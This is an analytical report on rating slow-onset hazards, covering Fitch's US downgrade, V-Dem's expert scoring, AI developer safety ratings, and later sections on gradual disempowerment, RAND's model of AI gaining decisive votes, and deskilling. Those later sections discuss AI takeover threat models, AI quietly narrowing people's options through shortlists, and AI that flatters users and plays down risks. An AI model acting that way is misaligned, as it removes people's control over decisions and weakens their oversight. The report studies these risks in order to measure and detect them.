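On 1 August 2023, Fitch lowered its long-term rating of the United States from AAA to AA+. Gard (2023), in *Why Did Fitch Downgrade the U.S. Long-Term Rating?*, quotes its reasons. Fitch expected public finances to worsen over the next three years, and government debt was high and growing. It also saw an "erosion of governance" over the previous two decades, compared with other countries rated AA or AAA.

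Fitch's main evidence of erosion was a series of standoffs over the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing that Congress has to raise periodically. Rugaber (2023) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Fitch had also raised the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. According to USAFacts' *What is the US credit rating, and what does its downgrade mean?*, Fitch had put the country on negative watch in May. Fitch dated the decline to the early 2000s but lowered the rating only once, by one notch.

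The White House said Fitch's decision to strip the U.S. of its AAA rating "defies reality". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen strongly disagreed with the decision and called it arbitrary and based on outdated data. Purvis and Kennedy (2023), in *As deficit hits $1.39 trillion, Fitch strips U.S. of 'AAA' rating*, also describe criticism from Wall Street and say leading economists were "puzzled". The complaint about old data is hard to avoid when rating a slow decline, because evidence that covers twenty years is mostly old and a critic can always fairly ask what has changed since last month.

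Other agencies reached different conclusions about the United States. S&P had removed the country's AAA rating in 2011, and the Los Angeles Times' *Fitch downgrades U.S. credit rating, citing mounting debt and political rifts* (2023) notes that S&P also pointed to partisan divisions. DBRS Morningstar, a smaller agency, confirmed its AAA rating at about the time of Fitch's downgrade. Moody's was the last of the three largest agencies to lower its top rating. It did so in May 2025, almost fourteen years after S&P, and mainly cited debt and interest costs.

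Nobody can check which agency had the best timing, because at the average default rate for AA companies, a single borrower would default about once in 5,000 years. Fitch's downgrade is weak evidence that agencies will act on governance alone, because Fitch could also cite a debt figure. A rater of human oversight would have no equivalent figure.

### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

The World Bank's 35 sources include scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. About 4,200 experts answer V-Dem's questions on subjects such as judges' independence and political killings, usually by choosing from a short scale. For example, a country may respect its citizens' freedom from political killings "somewhat" (2), "mostly" (3) or "fully" (4). About five experts independently rate each country for each year.

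Two experts may judge a country's conditions to be the same but choose different answers, one "somewhat" and the other "mostly". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) address this in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* with item response theory, a family of statistical models common in educational testing. They assume that each country has a true level on a continuous scale and that each expert perceives it with some error. The expert then picks an answer according to personal thresholds, the points on the scale where one answer changes to the next. The model estimates every expert's thresholds and reliability together with the countries' scores.

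V-Dem compares experts who know different countries by asking them to score anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Suppose Mary, a strict expert, and Bob, a lenient one, both score three vignettes and one real country.

| Case | Intended level | Mary's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette A | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette B | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Vignette C | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
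| Real country | Unknown | 2 | 3 |

Bob always answers one step higher than Mary. The model might estimate from many such answers that Mary answers 2 for anything between 0 and 1 on the underlying scale, and that Bob answers 3 for the same range. Mary's 2 and Bob's 3 for the real country would then be consistent, because both place it between 0 and 1. A simple average would give the country 2.5. If someone as lenient as Bob then replaced Mary, the average would rise to 3 even though nothing in the country had changed.

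Coders with the same thresholds can still differ in reliability. Suppose the country's true level is 0.5 and Mary's perceptions typically miss by 0.5. She will perceive a level between 0 and 1, and so answer 2, about 68% of the time. A coder with the same thresholds whose perceptions typically miss by 1 would answer 2 only 38% of the time. The model gives less weight to less reliable coders.

To help avoid overstating V-Dem's certainty, Pemstein and colleagues count a stretch of years in which no coder changes an answer as a single observation. If five coders give a northern European country top marks every year for seventy years, they have probably made one judgment about the whole period rather than seventy separate ones.

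They also found that coders' standards depend on what the coders are used to. When experts on the nineteenth century and experts on the modern period both code the years from 1900 to 1920, the nineteenth-century experts tend to score more generously, probably because most countries were less free in the era they study. V-Dem adjusts for this difference and asks new coders to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they judge the present against a long history.

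V-Dem publishes each score with a range that has a 68% chance of containing the true value, a much looser standard than the World Bank's 90%. It advises users that a difference between two scores is probably more than measurement error when their ranges do not overlap. If the errors in the two scores are equally large and independent, 68% ranges will fail to overlap about one time in six when nothing has changed, compared with about one in fifty for 90% ranges. V-Dem's real rate of false alarms may well be lower, since the same coders often score both years and repeat the same errors, but a user who checks 180 countries should still expect some.

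### Is democracy declining, or are the coders gloomier?

V-Dem's model gives each coder one set of thresholds for all years, which is a serious weakness when measuring slow change. If most coders have become stricter over the past decade, their ratings will fall, and most of that fall will appear in the model's estimates as a decline in democracy. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they largely assume there is no systematic bias beyond what the thresholds capture.

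V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political freedom, both reported a global decline in democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked instead at things that anyone can count, such as election results and killings of journalists, and found little global change over the same decade. They suggested that coders surrounded by alarming news may have marked countries down too readily, or that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in the counts.

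Leaders could plausibly be weakening democracy by subtler methods than election fraud. A president who controls the television stations does not need to stuff ballot boxes, so the count of fraudulent elections could fall as democracy gets worse. Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that its assessments cover civil liberties and much else besides electoral competition. V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends on what one means by democracy, and that countable indicators have gaps and biases of their own. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues took a middle route in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, using observable facts to predict coders' scores.

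V-Dem's researchers later tested directly whether experts' mood affects their ratings. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of the project's experts, about a fifth of those eligible, and found that 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked about half of the experts, chosen at random, to think about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. If pessimism about the world affects local judgments, this group should have rated their own countries lower than the other experts did.

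On a scale from 0 to 1, the group that saw the global question first gave an average rating of 0.31, and the other group gave 0.35. The difference of −0.04 was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.02). The researchers also asked about restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Seeing the global question first lowered those ratings by 0.08, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general mood out of judgments on their own subject.

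This is only partly reassuring. The interval for democracy includes −0.08, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurants. One extra question is also a weak treatment for people who have been reading about democratic decline for ten years.

Another comparison in the survey is less favourable to V-Dem. Marquardt and colleagues used the experts' past codings to predict how the scores would have changed with a different mix of moods. With the actual, mostly pessimistic mix, the median predicted change from 2012 to 2023 was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. With an equally optimistic mix, it was +0.04. The gap is small on that scale, as they say, but these experts' liberal-democracy codings fell by only 0.03 on average, so a shift in mood of that size could account for the whole decline. The comparison does not show that mood caused the decline, because experts who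 watch their own country deteriorate may have good reason to become gloomy about the world.

Large falls in individual countries are much harder to explain away. One step down on a five-point question lowers the score by 0.25, several times the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic predictions. Little and Meng (2024) say in their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everyone in the debate agrees some countries are backsliding. The World Bank's scores fit this view, although they rely partly on the same experts. About 12% of countries clearly declined in voice and accountability between 2004 and 2024, while the global average showed no clear trend. The sensible reading is that democracy has declined in a substantial minority of countries, but the size of any worldwide decline is still uncertain.

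### Telling a worse world from a stricter rater

Anyone who asks experts to score a slow-onset hazard will face the same ambiguity. Agreement between the experts won't resolve it, because their standards may all have drifted together. With human oversight of AI, standards could easily drift the other way. Reviewers who have only ever had four minutes for each claim may consider that normal, just as historians who study the nineteenth century are used to less freedom. Scores would then stay steady while oversight got worse.

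Vignettes offer a partial check if the rater repeats some of them, unchanged, every year. Suppose a panel scores the same description of an office 2.0 out of 4 for oversight in 2027 and 2.6 in 2031. The panel has become more lenient, so a real office that scored 2.0 in both years has probably got worse. New panel members should also score the old vignettes and overlap with the people they replace. These steps would detect a change in standards, but not whether experts applying the same standards have become too trusting or too suspicious of the evidence from real offices.

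That also requires things the rater can count. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), subjective measures are more open to bias, but objective ones can miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure. The choice of what to count also matters. The share of claims that a human approves would have stayed at 100% throughout the insurer's decline, much as elections can continue under a government that has ensured it will win them. But the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch would probably have fallen. If the experts' scores and a count like that one diverge, the rater should find out why before changing the rating.

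## How are AI developers and systems rated today?

In mid-2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received two similar-looking ratings. The credit agency KBRA rated it BB+ in June. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave it a C+ for safety.

KBRA rates Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade, as its opinion of how likely the company is to repay its debts. A panel of experts judged how well the company manages the dangers of its technology and gave it an average grade of C+, which none of the eight other developers compared exceeded. Lenders can get a rough idea of what BB+ means from S&P's records, which show that BB companies have defaulted at an average of 0.56% a year, but there are no records of how often C+ developers cause serious harm.

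### A credit rating built on limited disclosure

KBRA's rating was not reported in the news until October, in articles such as the Financial Times' *Anthropic assigned highest junk credit rating in June* (2026). The rating concerns the riskiest part of a deal to buy computer chips. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains the deal. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt.

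The other $4.5 billion has no such promise, and its lenders are last in line for repayment. They depend mainly on Anthropic, so they charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. On $4.5 billion, the difference is about $124 million a year.

An agency rating a borrower like this would usually build a financial model that projects income, spending and debt for several years, then test what happens if sales fall short. KBRA reportedly did not have enough information to do this. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* reports that KBRA saw revenue, adjusted operating income and internal forecasts, and used a risk scoring system instead of a full model. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site, and its article relays unnamed reports. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* also describes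 limited disclosure, though it does not mention KBRA. Some lenders who considered the unprotected notes said they had not seen Anthropic's numbers in detail, and a few turned the deal down for that reason.

A scorecard lets analysts produce a rating even when information is missing, because they can always enter a best guess. But the final number doesn't show which entries were guesses. In the earlier scorecard, a company's debt burden carried half the weight and the total was 5.2. If the analysts knew only that the debt burden should score between 4 and 8, the total could be anything from 4.2 to 6.2. They might still enter 6 and publish the letter rating for 5.2.

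Anthropic's later filings disclosed the size of its financial obligations. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the company owed $6.2 billion at the end of June. Its leases that had not yet started, mostly for computing, had grown from about $50 billion to $321 billion in six months. By November, its spending commitments had reached about $900 billion. KBRA may have known some of this in June, but an investor who saw only the BB+ rating could not tell.

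Another small agency has reached a similar view. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* describes a second chip deal, worth $63 billion, in which Anthropic's lease payments support $18 billion of junior debt. KBRA rated that debt BB+, and Morningstar DBRS rated it BB, one notch lower.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings of Anthropic by late October. A month later, the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) cited bond-fund managers who expected all three to rate the company in the double-B range.

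Anthropic's credit rating will affect what it pays to borrow. The Business Times describes a $15 billion credit line whose interest rate depends on the company's rating. Anthropic would pay 1.25 percentage points over a benchmark at BBB- and 0.75 points at A. If it borrowed the full amount, the better rating would save it $75 million a year. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's bankers have pressed for investment grade, and the lower borrowing costs help explain why. No known loan contract charges a developer more for a lower safety grade.

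### How the Future of Life Institute grades safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year. For the fourth edition (Summer 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before its release | C+ | F |
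| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable danger thresholds trigger specific responses | B- | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for employees who report safety concerns | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ | D- |

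The institute's staff first gather evidence on each company from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey this time. The reviewers, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then give each company a letter grade in each domain they review. They grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could get an A, or all could fail. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

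The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

### What a cut-off can do to a letter

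The published letters are consistent with a rule that a company earns a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value, such as 2.7 for a B- or 2.3 for a C+. The scores and published grades in the table below come from the Future of Life Institute. The last column shows the letter each company would get if the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
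|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Five of the nine scores lie within 0.05 of a grade cut-off. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+, the grade it had held since the previous winter, by 0.02. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise six companies by one step and leave only Mistral with an F. One of the institute's main findings, that the United States, China and Europe each have one failing company, therefore depends on the rounding rule.

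A single reviewer can also change a company's letter grade. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but suppose five people graded each one. If one of them had graded Anthropic one step higher in every domain, for example B instead of B-, its domain averages and overall score would each have risen by 0.06 to 0.08. The overall score would then have been at least 2.72, which is a B-. If one reviewer had given OpenAI a B instead of a C in just one of the six domains, its overall score would have risen by 1.0 ÷ (5 × 6), or about 0.03, which would have been enough to keep its C+.

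The ranking is more reliable than the letter grades. OpenAI scores 0.38 below Anthropic and 0.27 above Google DeepMind, and one slightly more generous reviewer could not close either gap. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied, only 0.01 apart. The numerical scores are therefore more useful than the letter grades that newspapers mostly print.

Averaging the domains equally is a more serious problem, because a company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 3.33 and receive a B+. Its openness about today's products would offset its lack of a credible plan to control more powerful ones. Fitch's climate score has the same weakness. The actual grades followed a similar pattern, with the leading companies doing best in information sharing and worst in existential safety.

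### Weaker pledges, steady grades

The most relevant finding for slow-onset hazards in the Future of Life Institute's index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

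Companies have a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals may overtake it. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they support having the option of a coordinated slowdown. However, the institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. The proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

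Reviewers could detect the change because the pledges were public and anyone could compare the old wording with the new. Anthropic still kept its C+, and Meta rose from D to D+. Improvements in other areas may well have justified those grades, but someone who followed only the letter grades would have missed the retreat.

Letter grades can also change for reasons unrelated to a company's conduct. This edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's one-grade drop could come from either change, from worse practices, or from a combination. The institute could check for this by asking its panel to grade the same invented company in every edition, an approach similar to V-Dem's vignettes.

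### Is a low grade bad practice or bad disclosure?

Developers control most of the evidence about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish details about this.

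Some indicators reward cooperation or opinions directly. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. An endorsement might reflect a company's priorities, but a company that refused could still test its models more carefully than any other.

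The reviewers' views also matter. Axios notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Reviewers with these concerns will tend to set a high standard for an A. That would lower every company's grade but would not obviously favour one company over another, so it is a better reason to doubt the grades than to doubt the ranking.

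Mistral, the French developer that came last, objects to the index's method. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so customers can download a model, modify it and run it on their own machines. Mistral told Axios that this lets customers build in the safety controls they need, and that the index penalises the approach. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a danger.

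The objection is fair for some indicators, because a developer cannot watch for misuse on a customer's private computers and can do little to stop someone from removing a watermark. The objection is much weaker for others. A company that releases open models can still publish a full safety framework and its governance structure, as the institute recommends to Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba also release downloadable models, and they scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

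A lower grade for Mistral may be right even where the company cannot control the outcome. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a rating of danger to others should take that into account, though a rating of how responsibly a company behaves might reasonably ignore it. The index mixes the two kinds of rating, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

### Grading what developers promise

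A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute assesses these documents using indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes its own ratings. The institute's own panel assigns the scores.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more detailed assessment by SaferAI's researchers. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them.

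The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by learning from each other, but they would still miss nearly half of the available marks.

One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Aircraft designers must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which conventionally means less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Few AI developers name any comparable figure. A company can say what level of risk it would refuse to accept, even though nobody has data on advanced AI like the decades of data engineers have on how valves and engines fail. The missing data is a good reason to be unsure whether a system meets the limit.

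The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B- in 2026, but none of the twelve frameworks SaferAI rated the year before scored above 35%. Companies have since revised their frameworks, which may explain part of the difference. Much of it probably comes from the raters using different standards, because a framework can be good for this industry and still fall far short of what a nuclear regulator would expect.

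Neither assessment can establish whether a company follows its framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to answering that question. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024, including promises to let outsiders test their models and to protect the models from theft. The paper used 30 indicators based on these commitments to check for public evidence that each company had done what it promised.

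OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The researchers could count only public information, and companies have good reason not to publish their security arrangements, so a company that scored zero may still protect its models. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they keep their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

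This design suits a promise with a clear test, such as whether a company has a programme that pays people for finding flaws. It is less informative when companies can do less and still technically keep the promise. For example, a company might give external testers a month with a new model one year and three days the next, and a researcher who asked only whether the testing programme existed would record "yes" both times.

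### Grading the systems themselves

Other ratings cover AI products instead of the companies that make them. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts that could lead to a harmful answer, in twelve categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. They then use other AI models to flag answers that break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

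The grade depends mostly on how a system compares with a reference, which MLCommons built from small, freely available models. If the reference gave rule-breaking answers to 2% of the prompts, the grades would be as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Share of rule-breaking answers, if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference scores | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1% to 1% |
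| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference's rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | Above 6% |

Unlike most safety ratings, AILuminate's grades correspond to counts of events. Its test of 12,000 prompts produces enough answers to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3% with confidence. The standard for the top grade is fixed, which gives developers a constant target. The middle grades, however, depend on reference models. If MLCommons replaced these with newer and safer models, a chatbot could fall from "good" to "fair" even if its answers were no worse.

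However, it counts harmful answers to test prompts, which are weak evidence of what happens when people rely on the system at work. The home insurer's claims system could respond safely to every test prompt and still undervalue thousands of damaged roofs.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps businesses insure AI products, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. An outside auditor checks a company's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. A company that meets the requirements gets a one-year certificate but must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

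A certificate is simpler than a rating because a company either has one or doesn't. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether an agent meets a minimum standard, but it is a poor way to track gradual change. Suppose an agent had to resist 95% of simulated attacks to pass, and its quarterly results over a year were 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%. It would keep the same certificate all year, even though the share of successful attacks had quadrupled. Buyers could see the trend if the company published the quarterly results.

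### Good grades and a failing office

The home insurer's reviewers could have lost the time and skill to check the claims system's drafts even if the system's developer had the best safety grade in the industry, the underlying model was rated "very good" on AILuminate, and the finished agent had an AIUC-1 certificate.

All three ratings could have stayed the same throughout. The developer's policies did not change, and the model kept refusing to help with crimes. An auditor who asked whether a person approved every decision would have found that someone did. The loss happened among the insurer's own staff, where none of these raters would normally look.

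Nearly all current ratings draw on documents, policies and tests of how a system behaves now. These are sensible things to grade and much cheaper to examine than a thousand workplaces. They can also capture part of human oversight. For instance, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Both points concern who has the authority to stop an AI system. A policy document won't show whether people still have the skill and time to use that authority well.

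The institute recognises part of this gap. It says that its benchmarks miss harms such as the erosion of users' cognitive independence and the concentration of power, and that many such harms are hard to quantify, attribute or compare between companies. It hopes to cover more of them in later editions.

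## What would show that human oversight is eroding?

To catch a decline like the home insurer's, a rater needs evidence about people at work and a clear idea of how oversight might erode. The best-known account of such erosion is Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument about gradual disempowerment.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue, in roughly five steps, that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to take it. Many stories of AI catastrophe instead involve power-seeking systems suddenly seizing control.

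1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at nearly everything an economy, a culture or a government needs, including making decisions.
2. Organisations that keep people in those roles fall behind competitors that don't, so each one hands over more work, even if nobody wants the overall result.
3. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. A state that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. That reason weakens once AI does the work.
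4. Losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to resist. People with little economic weight have less influence over politics, and the resulting laws may favour further automation.
5. Eventually, people can no longer reverse the process.

The last step, permanent disempowerment, is the hardest to meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. They might still be numerous, rich and formally in charge. The insurer's reviewers have lost much of their influence over claims, but the company could still pay to hire and train people to regain it.

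In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts parts of the argument but doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. Most people might lose influence, but a small group would have a great deal of it.

Defenders reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people can own things in name without controlling them. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power visibly, through civil war and revolution.

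Davidson also thinks the argument depends on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Well-aligned AI advisers would warn powerful people that they were about to lose control. Handing decisions to such systems might even be wise, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. But an AI system has to be aligned with someone, and a claims system that does what the insurer wants could still leave claimants with no say.

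Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, competition rewards companies whose AI flatters users and plays down the risks. He still guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios assume feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people organise and resist, so the trend could stall or reverse. Jedlička does not find this especially comforting, because the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive. A rater should at least choose indicators that can improve as well as decline.

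The disagreement is mostly about where the process ends, so a rater can measure its early stages without deciding whether a few owners would keep control. Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, which is a good reason to start measuring. People can use that time only if they notice the problem while they still have the skills to fix it.

### RAND's model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to track the loss of influence. Their report for RAND, an American research institute, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if it lost any one member.

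The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

Suppose five people at the insurer vote on very large claims, and three votes decide a claim. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Whenever a member retires, the insurer gives the vacant vote to the same AI system.

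| Votes held by the AI | People voting | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10, each with three people | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 10, each with three members | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4: the AI with any one person, or all three people | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1: the AI alone | 0 of 1 |

After the second retirement, people can still overrule the AI if all three agree. After the third, the AI decides every claim, although two people still attend and vote. People's share of the votes has fallen steadily, from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%, but they can no longer win a vote without the AI.

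The last row matches the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A rater also needs the metrics for coalition size and membership, because having only one minimal coalition is not alarming by itself. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, and it contains every juror.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose influence over decisions. In the example, people leaving the decision is human disenfranchisement, and the AI gaining votes is AI enfranchisement. The third pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. Suppose all five voters are human, but they must choose one of three repair firms that an AI picked from a list of forty. Every minimal coalition is still human, but the AI has already ruled out 37 firms.

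In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls AI shortlisting of options the subtlest pathway, because people may never learn which options the AI left out. To detect it, a rater would have to treat the shortlist as a separate decision and ask who could change it.

The interview also gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible. AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to exercise it, and removing AI from many organisations at once would be expensive and complicated. The last two are already problems at the insurer, even though no AI there has a formal vote.

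The model works best where the decision rules are clear. On paper, each of the insurer's reviewers can block any draft, so every decisive coalition includes people. An analyst can tell whether that veto has any effect in practice only with evidence of how reviewers behave.

### Does using AI weaken people's skills?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can count what doctors find when the AI is off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

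In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

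The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

This was a before-and-after comparison covering about three months on each side, so AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a changing mix of patients could also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. The doctors may have become used to a prompt on the screen and looked less carefully without it. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they probably did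 not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

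| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

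The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish rate included adenomas of any size while the Norwegian measure left out the smallest polyps. Doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny growths without missing more large ones. Some evidence also suggests that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI later performed better, though they studied only six doctors.

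Patients can benefit from AI even if doctors become worse without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system, where AI raised adenoma detection regardless of the doctor's skill. A hospital that switched off the AI to protect its doctors' skills might miss more cancers. The lost skill matters when the AI fails or makes a mistake that only a skilled doctor would catch.

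### Reviewers who stop looking

People can also keep their skills but fail to use them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% when the pilots had the information to catch the mistake.

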